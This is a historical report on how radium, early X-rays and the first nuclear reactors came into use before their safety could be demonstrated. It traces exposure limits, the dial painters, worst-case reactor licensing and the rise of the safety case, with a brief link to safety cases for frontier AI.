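# Hazardous technologies put into use before their safety could be shown

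## What it means to show that a technology is safe

In October 1957 a fire broke out in one of the two reactors that Britain had built at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, to make plutonium for its bombs. The cooling air left through tall chimneys. These had filters only because Sir John Cockcroft, director of the Harwell atomic laboratory, had called for them when construction was already well advanced. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the office of Sir Christopher Hinton, who ran the construction, had nicknamed the filters "Cockcroft's follies".

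When those reactors started up, Britain had no licensing law requiring operators to show beforehand that a reactor was safe enough to run, and engineers had no agreed way of showing it. Radium, X-ray machines, jet airliners, spacecraft, deepwater oil wells and computer-controlled medical machines also went into use before anyone could make a strong argument that they were safe. This report covers what evidence each industry had at the start, what that evidence could show, and how the methods of checking caught up. The same questions now apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed borrowing a method for these models from nuclear power and aviation.

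For most of industrial history, engineers learned about safety from accidents. John Rushby's *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) gives two British examples. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery and blocked the only shaft, suffocating 204 miners. A new law then required at least two ways out of every seam. Steam boilers improved in the same way. Explosions fell from 561 between 1866 and 1875, which killed 636 people, to 317 between 1886 and 1895, which killed 185, even though factories were moving to much higher pressures. Learning from accidents works well while new machines resemble old ones, but it gives little warning of new kinds of failure and begins only after someone has been hurt.

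### Hazard, risk and assurance

The Office for Product Safety and Standards' *OPSS risk lexicon* defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm". Risk includes how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. *Steps needed to manage risk*, from Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, asks employers to judge both. A tank of chlorine is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk depends on the valves, the people who work them and the number of houses downwind.

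Under the Health and Safety Executive's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear power reactors* (1979), British nuclear inspectors could accept a larger radiation dose to the public from a fault that was less likely to happen. A fault likely to happen more than once in a reactor's life of about 30 years should expose the public to no more than a thirtieth of the annual dose limit. For rarer faults that were still likely to happen at least once in a programme of about 100 reactors, the ceiling was the full annual limit. For even rarer faults, it was the dose at which the authorities would consider emergency measures.

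A safety demonstration is an argument, backed by evidence and made before a system goes into use, that the system's risk in a stated use is acceptably low, not that it is zero. The use has to be stated because, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, hazards lie in a system's surroundings, so nobody can judge its safety without knowing where and how people will use it. For this reason, American aviation regulators certify aeroplanes, engines and propellers but not software by itself, which they assess as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

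Assurance is the work of gaining justified confidence that a system is safe, and the methods for doing so. It can't guarantee safety, because the circumstances a system may encounter and the ways it may fail are potentially endless, as Rushby notes, while the people checking it have limited time and money.

### How a safety case fits together

A safety case is one way to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has three parts: a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence is enough to establish the claim. Technical standards usually require only the evidence. For example, the guidelines for airliner software list 71 objectives for the most critical programs but do not explain why a program that meets all of them is safe. The committee that wrote the list presumably had reasons, which a safety case would state explicitly so that reviewers could challenge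 them.

A guide for British nuclear inspectors, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), offers a sample claim: it is safe to restart a reactor with its graphite in its current condition and to run it for a given number of years at normal power. Graphite blocks make up the core of such a reactor and form the channels for its control rods, and they can crack with age. "Safe" and "current condition" are too vague to test, so the operator has to sharpen them. Suppose it restates part of the claim like this: throughout the period, the control rods will still drop into the core and stop the reaction, even in an earthquake. That would follow from three smaller claims:

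- No more than a certain number of blocks have cracked so far.
- New cracks will appear no faster than a certain rate.
- The rods still drop freely through a core with as many cracks as those two figures allow.

Camera inspections might support the claim about existing cracks, laboratory measurements on graphite samples might support the claim about new ones, and trials on a rig with deliberately cracked blocks might support the claim about the rods. An argument is still needed for why the inspected channels are representative of all of them, why the rig behaves like a reactor core, and why the three smaller claims together establish the larger one. The Office for Nuclear Regulation says that evidence has no value if nobody has linked it to a claim.

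Most steps in such an argument make the conclusion likely without proving it. Rushby gives the example of arguing that an aircraft component is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between them. This step holds only if the component has no other mode of operation, and the evidence will not cover a mode that nobody thought of. A good reviewer therefore looks for reasons why each step might fail, which specialists call defeaters. The burden of proof also helps, because in the method Buhl and colleagues describe, the system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer makes the case that it is safe.

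A safety case can also look thorough and be wrong. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had touched an exposed hot pipe, as the judge Charles Haddon-Cave (2017) recounted in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The Nimrod had a safety case, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors an appendix on that document's shortcomings. It warns them that a detailed structure can create "an illusion of proficiency and rigour".

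### How Britain came to require safety cases

Accounts of the safety case often date it to 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, write that Britain formally introduced it for the nuclear industry that year. Rushby writes that the industry began using safety cases in the 1950s, after the Windscale fire, and that legislation required them from 1965.

The Windscale fire led the UK Parliament to pass the first Nuclear Installations Act in 1959, which introduced licensing, and led to the creation of a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, which is still in force, consolidated that law with later changes. Its licensing sections forbade anyone except the Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran Windscale, to operate a reactor without a licence,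 and the Authority kept its exemption until the 1990s. The sections also let the minister attach whatever conditions seemed desirable "in the interests of safety", but they do not contain the phrase "safety case". The duty to argue for safety grew out of the licence conditions and the inspectors' practice. The Health and Safety Executive's 1979 principles call the licensee's document a "safety report", and the 1992 version calls it "a written demonstration of safety". Today a standard licence condition requires an adequate safety case by that name.

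In the early 1970s, Britain's nuclear inspectorate halted construction of the reactors at Hartlepool because an inspector was unhappy with the design of the steam generators. The redesign took nearly 18 months. The national electricity company did not want such objections halfway through construction again, and Nuclear Engineering International traces the safety report that now comes before construction to that dispute. Later in the decade, British engineers were preparing for an American reactor design with computers in its emergency shutdown system. Safety cases were then written as one long description of the plant, and the engineers found no good way to fit computers into them. According to Rushby, they responded by requiring an explicit argument connecting the evidence to the safety goals. Researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard turned this into a general method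 in the 1990s.

By then other industries had taken up the idea. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) links its development to Windscale and to two later disasters, the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works, which killed 28 people, and the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167. After Piper Alpha, Britain required safety cases offshore, and within a decade reportable accidents in the industry had fallen by more than 75 percent. That is encouraging, but the industry made other changes in those years, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects from those of the safety case. In *Safety Cases* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins looked for research on whether the method makes systems safer and found very little. Support for the method still rests mostly on plausible reasoning and the good opinion of the engineers who use it.

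### Four reasons why a demonstration may be missing

The term "untested technology" covers at least four different situations in industry. When factories began employing women to paint watch dials with radium, nobody understood what the element did once it lodged in a worker's bones. The builders of the first power reactors knew that radiation harms the body, but they had no method for estimating how often a reactor would fail badly enough to release it. NASA, the American space agency, had such a method during the Apollo programme but disliked its discouraging results and set it aside. Oil companies drilling in deep water relied on the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed for sealing a runaway well, without proof that it would work in a real blowout.

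The differences affect both blame and remedies. A radium company in 1915 could not have looked up the answer, but NASA's managers could have kept asking for the estimate. More research on the effects of oil spills would not have shown whether a valve closes.

### Being safe and being known to be safe

A technology can be safe before anyone can show that it is. Suppose a new airliner crashes either once per million flights or once per thousand, and an inspector considers the two rates equally likely. The aircraft then makes 100 test flights without a crash. The chance of this is 99.99 percent at the lower rate and about 90 percent (0.999^100) at the higher one. Since the aircraft would probably have passed at either rate, the inspector has learned almost nothing, and the probability that it has the lower rate rises from 50 percent to between 52 and 53 percent.

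If the tests continue to 5,000 flights, still without a crash, the inspector can be over 99 percent sure of having the safer aircraft. The more dangerous one would get that far less than 1 percent of the time. The aircraft is the same as it was on the first day, but there is now much stronger evidence that it is the safer one.

The fair way to judge a decision to put a technology into use is by the evidence people had when they made it. An early period without accidents does not show that the decision was right, because a fairly dangerous machine will often have one too. A single crash also does not prove that the people who called an aircraft safe were careless, since an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per flight will sometimes happen.

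Engineering knowledge also provides evidence of safety, in addition to counting flights. An inspector who has seen the stress calculations and the wing tests does not start from even odds. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they don't crash in tests. Judging an airliner safe depends on such knowledge, because regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the entire service life of all aircraft of a type, and no test programme of practical length can confirm so low a rate.

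### Seven kinds of evidence

Industries have used seven main kinds of evidence about safety. They can produce three of these (worst-case analysis, calculated probabilities and physical tests) before anyone depends on the technology. The other four build up only while people are exposed to it.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show at best | Leading case |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | That a harm exists, and roughly how much exposure causes it. | Radium and early X-rays |
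| Worst-case analysis | That a plant would withstand the accidents its designers thought of. | The first reactor licences |
| Calculated probabilities | How likely a disaster is, if the list of possible failures is complete and the figures for each are sound. | Later risk studies of reactors |
| Physical tests | That an object survives the conditions of the test, and perhaps conditions close to them. | The Comet, the first jet airliner |
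| A record without disasters | That disasters are not frequent. | Deepwater drilling |
| Accident reports | How a particular failure came about, once somebody has reported and investigated it. | The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine |
| Accumulated operation | An upper limit on the failure rate, as long as the system and its use stay much the same. | Aircraft and reactors with long service |

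## Evidence from the injured: radium, early X-rays and the first exposure limits

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and within months doctors were using them to find bullets and broken bones. Marie and Pierre Curie discovered radium in 1898. By 1903 the gem expert George Kunz had reportedly painted the hands of his watch with radium so he could read it in the dark, and by 1913 an American radium producer was publishing a journal in which doctors described their treatments. The evidence that X-rays and radium could be dangerous came from people they had injured.

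### Burns and the first yardstick

The first burns appeared in 1896. The engineer Elihu Thomson deliberately exposed himself to an X-ray tube for half an hour a day over several days and developed pain, swelling and blisters. According to Idaho State University, many prominent physicians still denied that the rays did harm or attributed the injuries to misuse. Others blamed static electricity or unusually sensitive patients, as the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* recounts. By 1900 most doctors and scientists accepted that too much exposure burned the skin, and they shortened exposures and stood further back.

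Clarence Dally, an assistant to Thomas Edison, developed cancer after years of working with X-ray tubes and testing them on his own hands. Surgeons removed parts of his hands and then both arms, and he died in 1904. Edison gave up X-ray work, but operators elsewhere went on testing the beam on their hands, and British radiologists were still warning against the practice in 1915. Dally's death proved that X-rays could kill, but nobody had measured his exposure, so it couldn't be used to work out how much a person could take. His death also encouraged the false inference that preventing burns would probably prevent cancer, because the known cancers had grown in badly burned skin.

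Reddening of the skin, or erythema, became the first measure of radiation dose because anyone could see it without an instrument. An "erythema dose" was the amount of radiation that would redden skin within a week or so. The radiologist U. V. Portmann called this unit "inconstant and indefinite" and pointed out that under one common definition at least a tenth of patients would show no reaction.

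In 1925 the German-American physicist Arthur Mutscheller used this unit to work out how thick the lead around an X-ray tube needed to be. He first needed to know what dose an operator could receive month after month without injury. He looked at several well-shielded installations whose operators seemed healthy, and estimated their exposure from the current and voltage of the tube, the filters, the distance and the working hours. He concluded that an operator would be safe with no more than a hundredth of an erythema dose every 30 days. This was the first widely used "tolerance dose", a dose that the body was supposed to be able to bear indefinitely. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Swedish physicist Rolf Sievert proposed a tenth of an erythema dose per year, which is close to Mutscheller's limit of about twelve hundredths a year.

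A few healthy operators could not support such a broad conclusion. If their exposure would eventually give one worker in 20 cancer, a group of 20 would still have a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of having no cases, even with lifelong follow-up. Mutscheller saw the operators in mid-career. Radiation-induced cancers usually take years or decades to appear, so an operator who looked well in 1924 might already have been developing one.

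Radiologists founded an international commission on radiation units in 1925 and another on protection in 1928. They also agreed on the roentgen, a unit based on how strongly the rays ionize air, which instruments could measure. The erythema dose turned out to be at least 500 roentgens. A hundredth of that dose each month is 5 roentgens, or 0.2 for each of 25 working days. The international protection commission adopted 0.2 roentgens a day as its limit in 1934. Its American counterpart halved the figure in 1936, and the lower limit also applied to the wartime atomic bomb project, according to the National Academies' *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine*. The unit had improved, but the evidence for the limits was still the absence of visible injury. A worker exposed to the full 0.2 roentgens every working day would have received about 60 a year, roughly twelve times what American law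 allows today.

### The dial painters

Unlike an X-ray beam, swallowed radium can expose a person to radiation for life, because the body treats it like calcium and stores some of it in the bones. Coursey (2022) reports in *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* that when the US Public Health Service examined government radium workers in 1922 and 1923, its doctors looked for burns and changes in the blood and did not make this connection.

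Many physicians thought that radium inside the body was good for people. Frederick Proescher, who directed a radium company's laboratory, injected 34 patients and wrote that they tolerated doses of up to 1,000 micrograms well. Rowland (1994), who had directed the main American follow-up of people with radium in their bodies, estimated that a woman injected with that amount had a 30 to 50 percent risk of later developing cancer of the bones or head. These cancers could appear anywhere from five to more than fifty years after the injection, so Proescher could easily have reported what he saw accurately.

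The largest group doctors could trace was the women who painted luminous watch dials. At its peak during the First World War, the company later called the U.S. Radium Corporation employed as many as 250 of them in Orange, New Jersey, some only 15 years old. To paint fine numerals, they drew the brush to a point between their lips. Frederick Flinn, a professor of industrial hygiene whom the company had hired, later went to a factory where painters pointed their brushes with a cloth instead, and collected the cloths for a week. From the paint on them, he estimated that a woman using her lips could have swallowed half a gram of paint a day. That much paint contained between 2.5 and 17 micrograms of radium, depending on whose figure for the paint's strength is right.

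In 1924 a dentist, Theodor Blum, described a former painter whose jawbone was decaying. People suspected phosphorus, zinc or dirty brushes. The company brought in a Harvard team, which concluded that radium was probably to blame, and then had the team delay its report because of pending lawsuits. But Flinn wrote in a 1926 paper that the industry posed no hazard. He changed his mind over the next two years, after a painter in Connecticut broke her thigh bone without falling and died with about 100 micrograms of radium in her body.

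Harrison Martland, the county's chief medical examiner, settled the matter by measuring radioactivity in the painters' bodies. In 1925 he and his colleagues detected gamma rays from living painters and radon, the gas that radium turns into, in their breath. After the painter Sarah Maillefer died that June, he burned samples of her bones to ash to estimate how much radium they held. By 1931 he had reported that 5 of 18 dead workers from the Orange plant had developed bone sarcoma, a cancer too rare for chance to plausibly explain five cases.

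The company's president was still resisting in June 1928, when he wrote to New York's health commissioner that the firm had kindly hired many people unfit for other work, and that the public now blamed radium for whatever ailed them. The objection is fair in general, because people may already be sick when they are hired, but it could not explain the radon in these workers' breath.

Five of the women had sued in 1927. To strengthen their case, doctors exhumed Amelia Maggia, the sister of two of them, whose death in 1922 had been attributed to syphilis, and found 48.4 micrograms of radium in her body. The physicist Elizabeth Hughes tested the five women's breath with an electroscope, in which a thin metal leaf loses its charge faster when radioactivity is present. The leaf lost its charge at least twice as fast as normal. Scientists acting for the company examined the same women in April 1928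 and reported no radium. The company settled in June without admitting liability. When its scientists repeated the examination in November with an outside specialist, he pronounced all five women radioactive. The company's president maintained that it would have had a perfect legal defence, partly because the women had sued too late. Their illnesses had taken longer to appear than the law allowed for bringing a claim.

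In 1929 the Department of Labor published a national count covering 31 plants. It listed 23 people dead and 19 living with radiation-related illness. Investigators could make such a count because employers kept lists of staff and painters remembered their colleagues. Nobody had a comparable list of the people who took radium as medicine. Customers bought some 400,000 bottles of Radithor, a radium drink, between 1925 and 1930, but Rowland could trace only a little over 80 users. Radithor went off the market after Eben Byers, a wealthy sportsman who had drunk about 1,400 bottles, died in 1932.

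### The 1941 radium standard

Military orders for luminous instruments rose sharply in 1940 and 1941, and the industry asked the National Bureau of Standards for safety rules. The bureau's committee of nine included Martland, Flinn, two representatives of radium companies and the physicist Robley Evans, who had spent a decade improving ways to measure radium in living people. Their handbook, *Safe Handling of Radioactive Luminous Compound* (1941), set a limit of 0.1 micrograms of radium in the body. Any worker whose breath test showed more had to change jobs at once. The committee also banned pointing brushes with the lips and wanted the paint to taste unpleasant.

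The limit of 0.1 micrograms of radium in the body was based on data from 27 people. Those with less than 0.5 micrograms had no apparent injuries, and those with 1.2 or more had injuries of varying severity. The limit was therefore a fifth of the level below which no injuries were apparent, and a twelfth of the lowest level at which they were. According to Coursey, the members chose a level they would be comfortable with if the workers were their own wives and daughters, but left that reasoning out of the handbook.

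With so few cases, the line between harmless and harmful was uncertain, and doctors later saw a malignant tumour in someone carrying only 0.45 micrograms. But the limit was also stricter than it looked, because the body loses most of its radium over time. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, remeasured psychiatric patients whom doctors had injected with known amounts of radium about twenty years earlier. They found that the fraction left in the body after *t* days was roughly 0.54 × *t*^−0.52, which is about 9 percent after a month but less than 1 percent after ten years. A painter with 0.5 micrograms ten years after a single intake would have absorbed about 66 micrograms, whereas a current worker with 0.1 micrograms a month after an intake would have absorbed about 1.1. Measured by intake, the safety margin was closer to sixtyfold than fivefold. Painters took in radium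 day by day, so the comparison is rough, but it explains how a limit based on 27 people held up as well as it did.

By the end of 1990 researchers had measured the radium in 2,403 people. Rowland reports that the risk of bone sarcoma in women seemed very low when less than 100 micrograms of radium had entered the blood. Above that, the risk rose steeply, with the square or cube of the amount. Most of the people exposed lived as long as their neighbours. Nobody who began dial work after 1925 had developed a cancer that the researchers attributed to radium.

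That last result is good news about the industry, but the limit doesn't explain most of it, because painters had largely stopped pointing their brushes with their lips some fifteen years before the committee met, and their radium intake had already fallen sharply. The follow-up was also incomplete. Researchers measured fewer than half of the 4,133 dial workers they identified, many early painters died before the search began, and the government ended the study in 1993 with more than 1,000 of its subjects still alive.

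### Does every dose add risk?

The radium figures look like evidence for a threshold, a dose below which no harm occurs. Evans argued that tumours take longer to appear at smaller doses, so that below a "practical threshold" the wait would exceed a human lifetime. Rowland found that the timing of the bone sarcomas did not support this, but he still thought the steep drop in risk at low doses might point to some kind of threshold.

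Genetic research challenged the idea of a harmless dose. In the 1920s and 1930s Hermann Muller irradiated fruit flies and argued that any dose could cause inherited mutations, in proportion to its size. If a single damaged cell can pass on a mutation or start a cancer, there is no obvious dose at which the chance becomes zero. In 1954 American advisers replaced the term "tolerance dose" with "maximum permissible dose", which no longer implied that the body could bear it without harm. From 1959 the international commission advised keeping exposure "as low as practicable". This approach rests on what is now called the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that halving the dose halves the added cancer risk but never removes it. Muller had warned of inherited harm decades earlier. Klos and Rentetzi (2026), in *The Genesis of the Linear No-Threshold Hypothesis*, attribute the delay in protecting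 reproductive health to unresolved scientific disputes, institutional caution and the difficulty of turning genetic theory and uncertain evidence into binding rules.

Studies of atomic bomb survivors support the model down to doses of about 10 rem, twice the annual American limit for workers. (A rem is roughly the dose from one roentgen of X-rays.) Critics point out that at lower doses cells repair damaged DNA and may adapt. Some also claim that a little radiation is beneficial. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found no compelling evidence for that claim and rejected three petitions that relied partly on it.

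In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear model and the rule based on it, which requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", not merely below the limit. In its proposed rule of July 2026, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, the commission kept the linear model as the best available and found no scientific basis for a threshold. It also cited an analysis suggesting that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. If so, a worker exposed to the annual limit of 5 rem would run some risk whether or not a threshold exists.

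The commission nevertheless proposed to drop the "as low as reasonably achievable" requirement. It argued that inspectors and operators had turned a test of reasonableness into pressure to reduce even tiny doses, whatever the cost. Fixed dose levels below the limit would instead trigger specific precautions. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the commission confirmed the science and then weakened the protection that follows from it. The America First Policy Institute wants a new scientific review of the model, with a deadline. The commission estimates that industry would save about $9.5 million a year. The Department of Energy had already dropped the requirement for the reactors it oversees. The American Institute of Physics reported that the commission planned to issue final rules in November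 2026. The changes could take effect in early 2027 if the commission adopts them, according to ASNT, a society for specialists in industrial testing.

More injury records are unlikely to end the argument. If 10,000 workers each receive 1 rem and the linear model is right, the usual estimate is that the radiation will kill about five of them. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers, so some 2,000 of these workers would die of cancer in any case, and chance alone commonly moves that number up or down by 40. Doctors cannot tell which deaths the radiation caused. Researchers would have to follow about 2.5 million such workers until they died for the excess to reach even twice the normal chance variation, and they would also need to know exactly how many cancer deaths to expect without the radiation. Martland needed only 18 deaths because the doses were enormous and the cancer was very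 rare.

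## Evidence from worst-case analysis: the first nuclear reactor licences

X-rays and radium injured people a few at a time, and doctors worked out safer doses by studying their injuries. Engineers could not learn about reactor accidents that way, because one bad accident might expose a whole city. Edward Teller, the physicist who chaired the first American committee on reactor safety, wrote that "the trials had to be on paper" (Mazuzan and Walker 1984, *Controlling the Atom*). Designers had to imagine the worst accident that could happen to a reactor and show that it would not seriously harm the public. Until the mid-1970s, American regulators licensed reactors mainly on this kind of evidence.

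### Trials on paper

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, created Teller's committee in 1947. Each designer had to describe the worst accident he could think of and the equipment that would prevent it. The committee then tried to think of a worse plausible accident, and if it could, it judged the analysis inadequate. The first engineer to join the committee resigned after one meeting, objecting that safeguards should rest on experience rather than theory, but nobody yet had the experience he wanted.

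In 1955 three committee members, McCullough, Mills and Teller, explained in *The safety of Nuclear Reactors* that they could not estimate the chance of an accident as an insurance company would, because there had been almost no serious reactor accidents to count. They attributed the lack of accidents partly to luck and called reactors "deceptively safe".

The danger came from fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms, which keep giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. For a reactor that has run for a long time at power *P*, the heat output *t* seconds after shutdown is roughly 0.07 × *P* × *t*^−0.2. An hour after shutdown, a reactor that normally produces 250 megawatts of heat therefore still produces about 3.4 megawatts. If the cooling fails, this heat can melt the fuel and release the fission products.

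### Distance, then containment

The committee's first answer was to keep reactors away from people. By 1948 it had a rule of thumb for the radius of the empty zone around a reactor:

radius in miles = 0.01 × √(heat output in kilowatts)

The rule assumed that half of the fission products escaped in a cloud, with no building to hold them in. It allowed for the weather and for the time people would need to leave. Even so, a person at the edge of the zone would receive a potentially fatal dose of 300 roentgens.

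A reactor producing 10 megawatts of heat needed empty land for one mile in every direction. A power station producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity generates about 3,000 megawatts of heat, so it needed about 17 miles in every direction, an area of more than 900 square miles. Electricity companies wanted to build close to their customers because long transmission lines are expensive, but they could hardly clear that much land near a city.

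Engineers at General Electric got around the problem by enclosing a reactor at West Milton, New York, in a large steel shell. Such containment buildings soon became normal for American power reactors. In 1956 Willard Libby, one of the Atomic Energy Commission's five commissioners, told a senator that a reactor could stand near a densely populated area if its containment would stop any significant radioactive release. The agency approved a site at Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City, for a reactor with two containments, one inside the other.

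This change mattered because distance protects people however an accident happens, whereas a building must survive the accident and not leak.

In 1958 the committee reviewed a small reactor planned for Elk River, Minnesota. The company calculated that a person standing at the edge of the site for eight hours after a meltdown could receive 4,800 rems to the thyroid. The committee and the agency's staff thought this far too high, but they approved the site on condition that the containment met its leakage limit and the company acquired more land. At a later meeting, a member pointed out that the committee had never analysed how likely such an accident was. The committee discussed this but reached no conclusion.

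### The maximum credible accident

Around 1960, regulators settled on planning for the "maximum credible accident", the most harmful release that a single equipment failure or operating error could cause. This was a middle course between planning for the worst conceivable accident, which would have required reactors to stand hundreds of miles from any town, and assuming that every safety device would work, which would have allowed reactors anywhere.

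For reactors cooled by ordinary water, regulators chose the complete break of a large coolant pipe as the accident to analyse. The escaping water would flash into steam, the fuel would melt, and some of the fission products would enter the containment building, which would stay intact. Clifford Beck, who led the agency's work on reactor hazards, negotiated the details with the committee. They assumed that all of the noble gases, half of the halogens (which include iodine) and 1 percent of the solids would escape from the fuel, and that the building would leak 0.1 percent of its contents a day.

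At that rate, about 0.008 percent of the contents escapes in two hours. Because half of the iodine has stayed in the fuel, the iodine that escapes is about one part in 24,000 of the reactor's total. The 1948 rule assumed that half of the total would escape, which is 12,000 times as much. Nearly all of the reduction came from assuming that the containment would work.

The siting rules of 1962 required each applicant to work out three distances from such an accident:

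- At the edge of the exclusion area, which the operator controlled, a person should receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid in the first two hours.
- At the outer edge of a surrounding "low population zone", a person should receive no more than the same doses over the entire accident.
- The nearest town of more than 25,000 people had to be at least a third further away than the edge of that zone.

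Twenty-five rem was the accepted once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose for radiation workers. No such standard existed for the thyroid, and Mazuzan and Walker call the figure of 300 "completely arbitrary". The committee worried that published numbers would look more certain than they were and discourage people from improving on them. Beck admitted that his figures were rough, but he preferred them to private judgments that no applicant could anticipate. The town of Jamestown, New York, had already complained that the agency was holding its proposed reactor to requirements that had not existed when the talks began. Beck was probably right that a rough public rule was better than private judgment, if only because people could argue with it.

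Regulators later used the term "design-basis accidents" for those that a plant must be designed to withstand without serious harm to the public. The list grew to include power surges and the loss of the water supply to the steam system, but the broken pipe remained the most demanding accident.

### WASH-740 and the liability cap

The siting rules did not cover an accident in which the containment failed. The Atomic Energy Commission had examined that possibility in 1957 in *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740. WASH-740 considered a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, located 30 miles upwind of a major city according to Nuclear Monitor (2007), a newsletter critical of nuclear power. In the worst case, half of the fission products escaped into the air. WASH-740 estimated that this could kill up to 3,400 people,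 injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. It might also contaminate up to 150,000 square miles, an area nearly the size of California.

The experts whom the agency polled put the chance of such a disaster at around one in a million per reactor per year. The agency also admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of the probability (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). The experts were giving opinions based on very few years of reactor operation. Readers therefore had a detailed estimate of the damage but almost no basis for judging how much to worry about it.

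Congress had asked for the study while it was deciding who would pay for a disaster. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and companies did not want to risk bankruptcy. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added up to $500 million of government money and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, or 8 percent of the worst damage estimated in WASH-740. Without the Act, victims might have received very little from a bankrupt company. But the cap also let companies build reactors without bearing the full cost of a worst-case accident, which they called extremely unlikely.

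The Act also required the safety committee, by then called the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, to review every application for a power reactor. Congress added this requirement partly because of a dispute over a reactor near Detroit.

### Fermi 1

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. They later named it after the physicist Enrico Fermi. It was a fast breeder, designed to make at least as much nuclear fuel as it used. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn in air and explode on contact with water.

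A much smaller breeder in Idaho had partly melted two months earlier, in an accident that took about two seconds. During an experiment, its fuel rods bent as they heated up, which sped up the chain reaction. An operator misunderstood an instruction and started with the slow shutdown method.

On 6 June 1956 the advisory committee wrote that it knew of no facts showing the Michigan reactor to be unsafe, but that there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that it would be safe at that site. The committee wanted more experiments, including research on whether a melted core could break the containment. Harvey Brooks, who led the committee's work on the project, thought experiments could probably settle the known questions. He worried more about surprises, many of which could be "matters of apparently trivial detail", and he believed the way to find them was to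 run a prototype first. The nearest thing to a prototype, a second breeder reactor in Idaho, was not due to start until 1959.

Congress had given the Atomic Energy Commission the job of both promoting and regulating nuclear power (Walker 1992, *Containing the Atom*). Before the agency had decided on the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August. The next day, another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the advisory committee's conclusions to the same subcommittee. The agency then offered the full letter to its congressional oversight committee, but only in confidence, and the committee sent it back. When the governor of Michigan asked for a copy, the agency refused.

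The agency issued the construction permit that August, leaving the open safety questions for later. Three labour unions, led by the United Auto Workers, challenged it. In 1960 a federal appeals court agreed that the agency had to make a firm finding of safety before construction began. The Supreme Court reversed in June 1961 by seven votes to two, holding that the law set up two steps. For a construction permit, the agency needed enough information to be reasonably confident that a safe reactor could be built and run at the site. It could leave the definitive finding until the company applied to operate the reactor, and the company was building at its own risk. Justice William Douglas wrote in dissent that once a company had spent millions, the pressure to let it operate would be hard to resist.

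Some questions about a new machine can be answered only once it is built, and Brooks himself expected to run low-power experiments on the completed reactor. But if a regulator leaves the hardest question until the plant is finished, refusing to license it becomes much more expensive.

The reactor started up in 1963. On 5 October 1966, while it was running well below full power, a piece of zirconium plate came loose at the bottom of the vessel and blocked the flow of sodium. Parts of two fuel assemblies melted. No one was hurt, and no dangerous amount of radioactivity escaped. Engineers had added the plate late in the design as a precaution against the effects of melting fuel. Ten years earlier, the company's consultants had described three possible accidents to Brooks and his colleagues, none of which began with a loose piece of metal: the sodium boiled away, a substance containing hydrogen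 entered the core, or melted fuel collapsed to the bottom of the vessel. The reactor ran again from 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

### Larger reactors

In 1959 a manager at the Chicago electricity company Commonwealth Edison said its Dresden reactor was large for the time but would look small next to a 500-megawatt plant. By 1966 companies were ordering reactors larger than 500 megawatts. By the formula in McCullough and colleagues, a reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat still gives off about 41 megawatts one hour after shutdown and 22 megawatts after one day.

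That year, experts reviewing new reactors for Dresden and Indian Point realized that in reactors this large, a melted core might burn through the steel vessel and then breach the containment. The problem became known as the "China syndrome", after a joke that the core would melt all the way to China. Until then, the maximum credible accident had been a melted core inside an intact building. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later recalled that experts had counted on containment to keep the consequences of even the worst accident at zero. Now they had to argue that a severe accident was possible but very unlikely.

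A 1965 update of WASH-740 raised the possible toll to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The agency did not publish the update.

Some members of the advisory committee wanted stronger containments, but General Electric proposed relying instead on emergency core cooling, a set of pumps and tanks that would flood the core after a pipe broke, with so many backups that a meltdown would not be credible. Beck answered that the company was overlooking the value of separate protections "which differ in nature and in objective". A task force nevertheless endorsed the industry's approach, and the agency moved its research from melted fuel to emergency cooling. One industry group said that further study of extreme accidents was unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur". Wellock takes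 this as a sign of the industry's confidence, but the group was also assuming what the research was supposed to find out.

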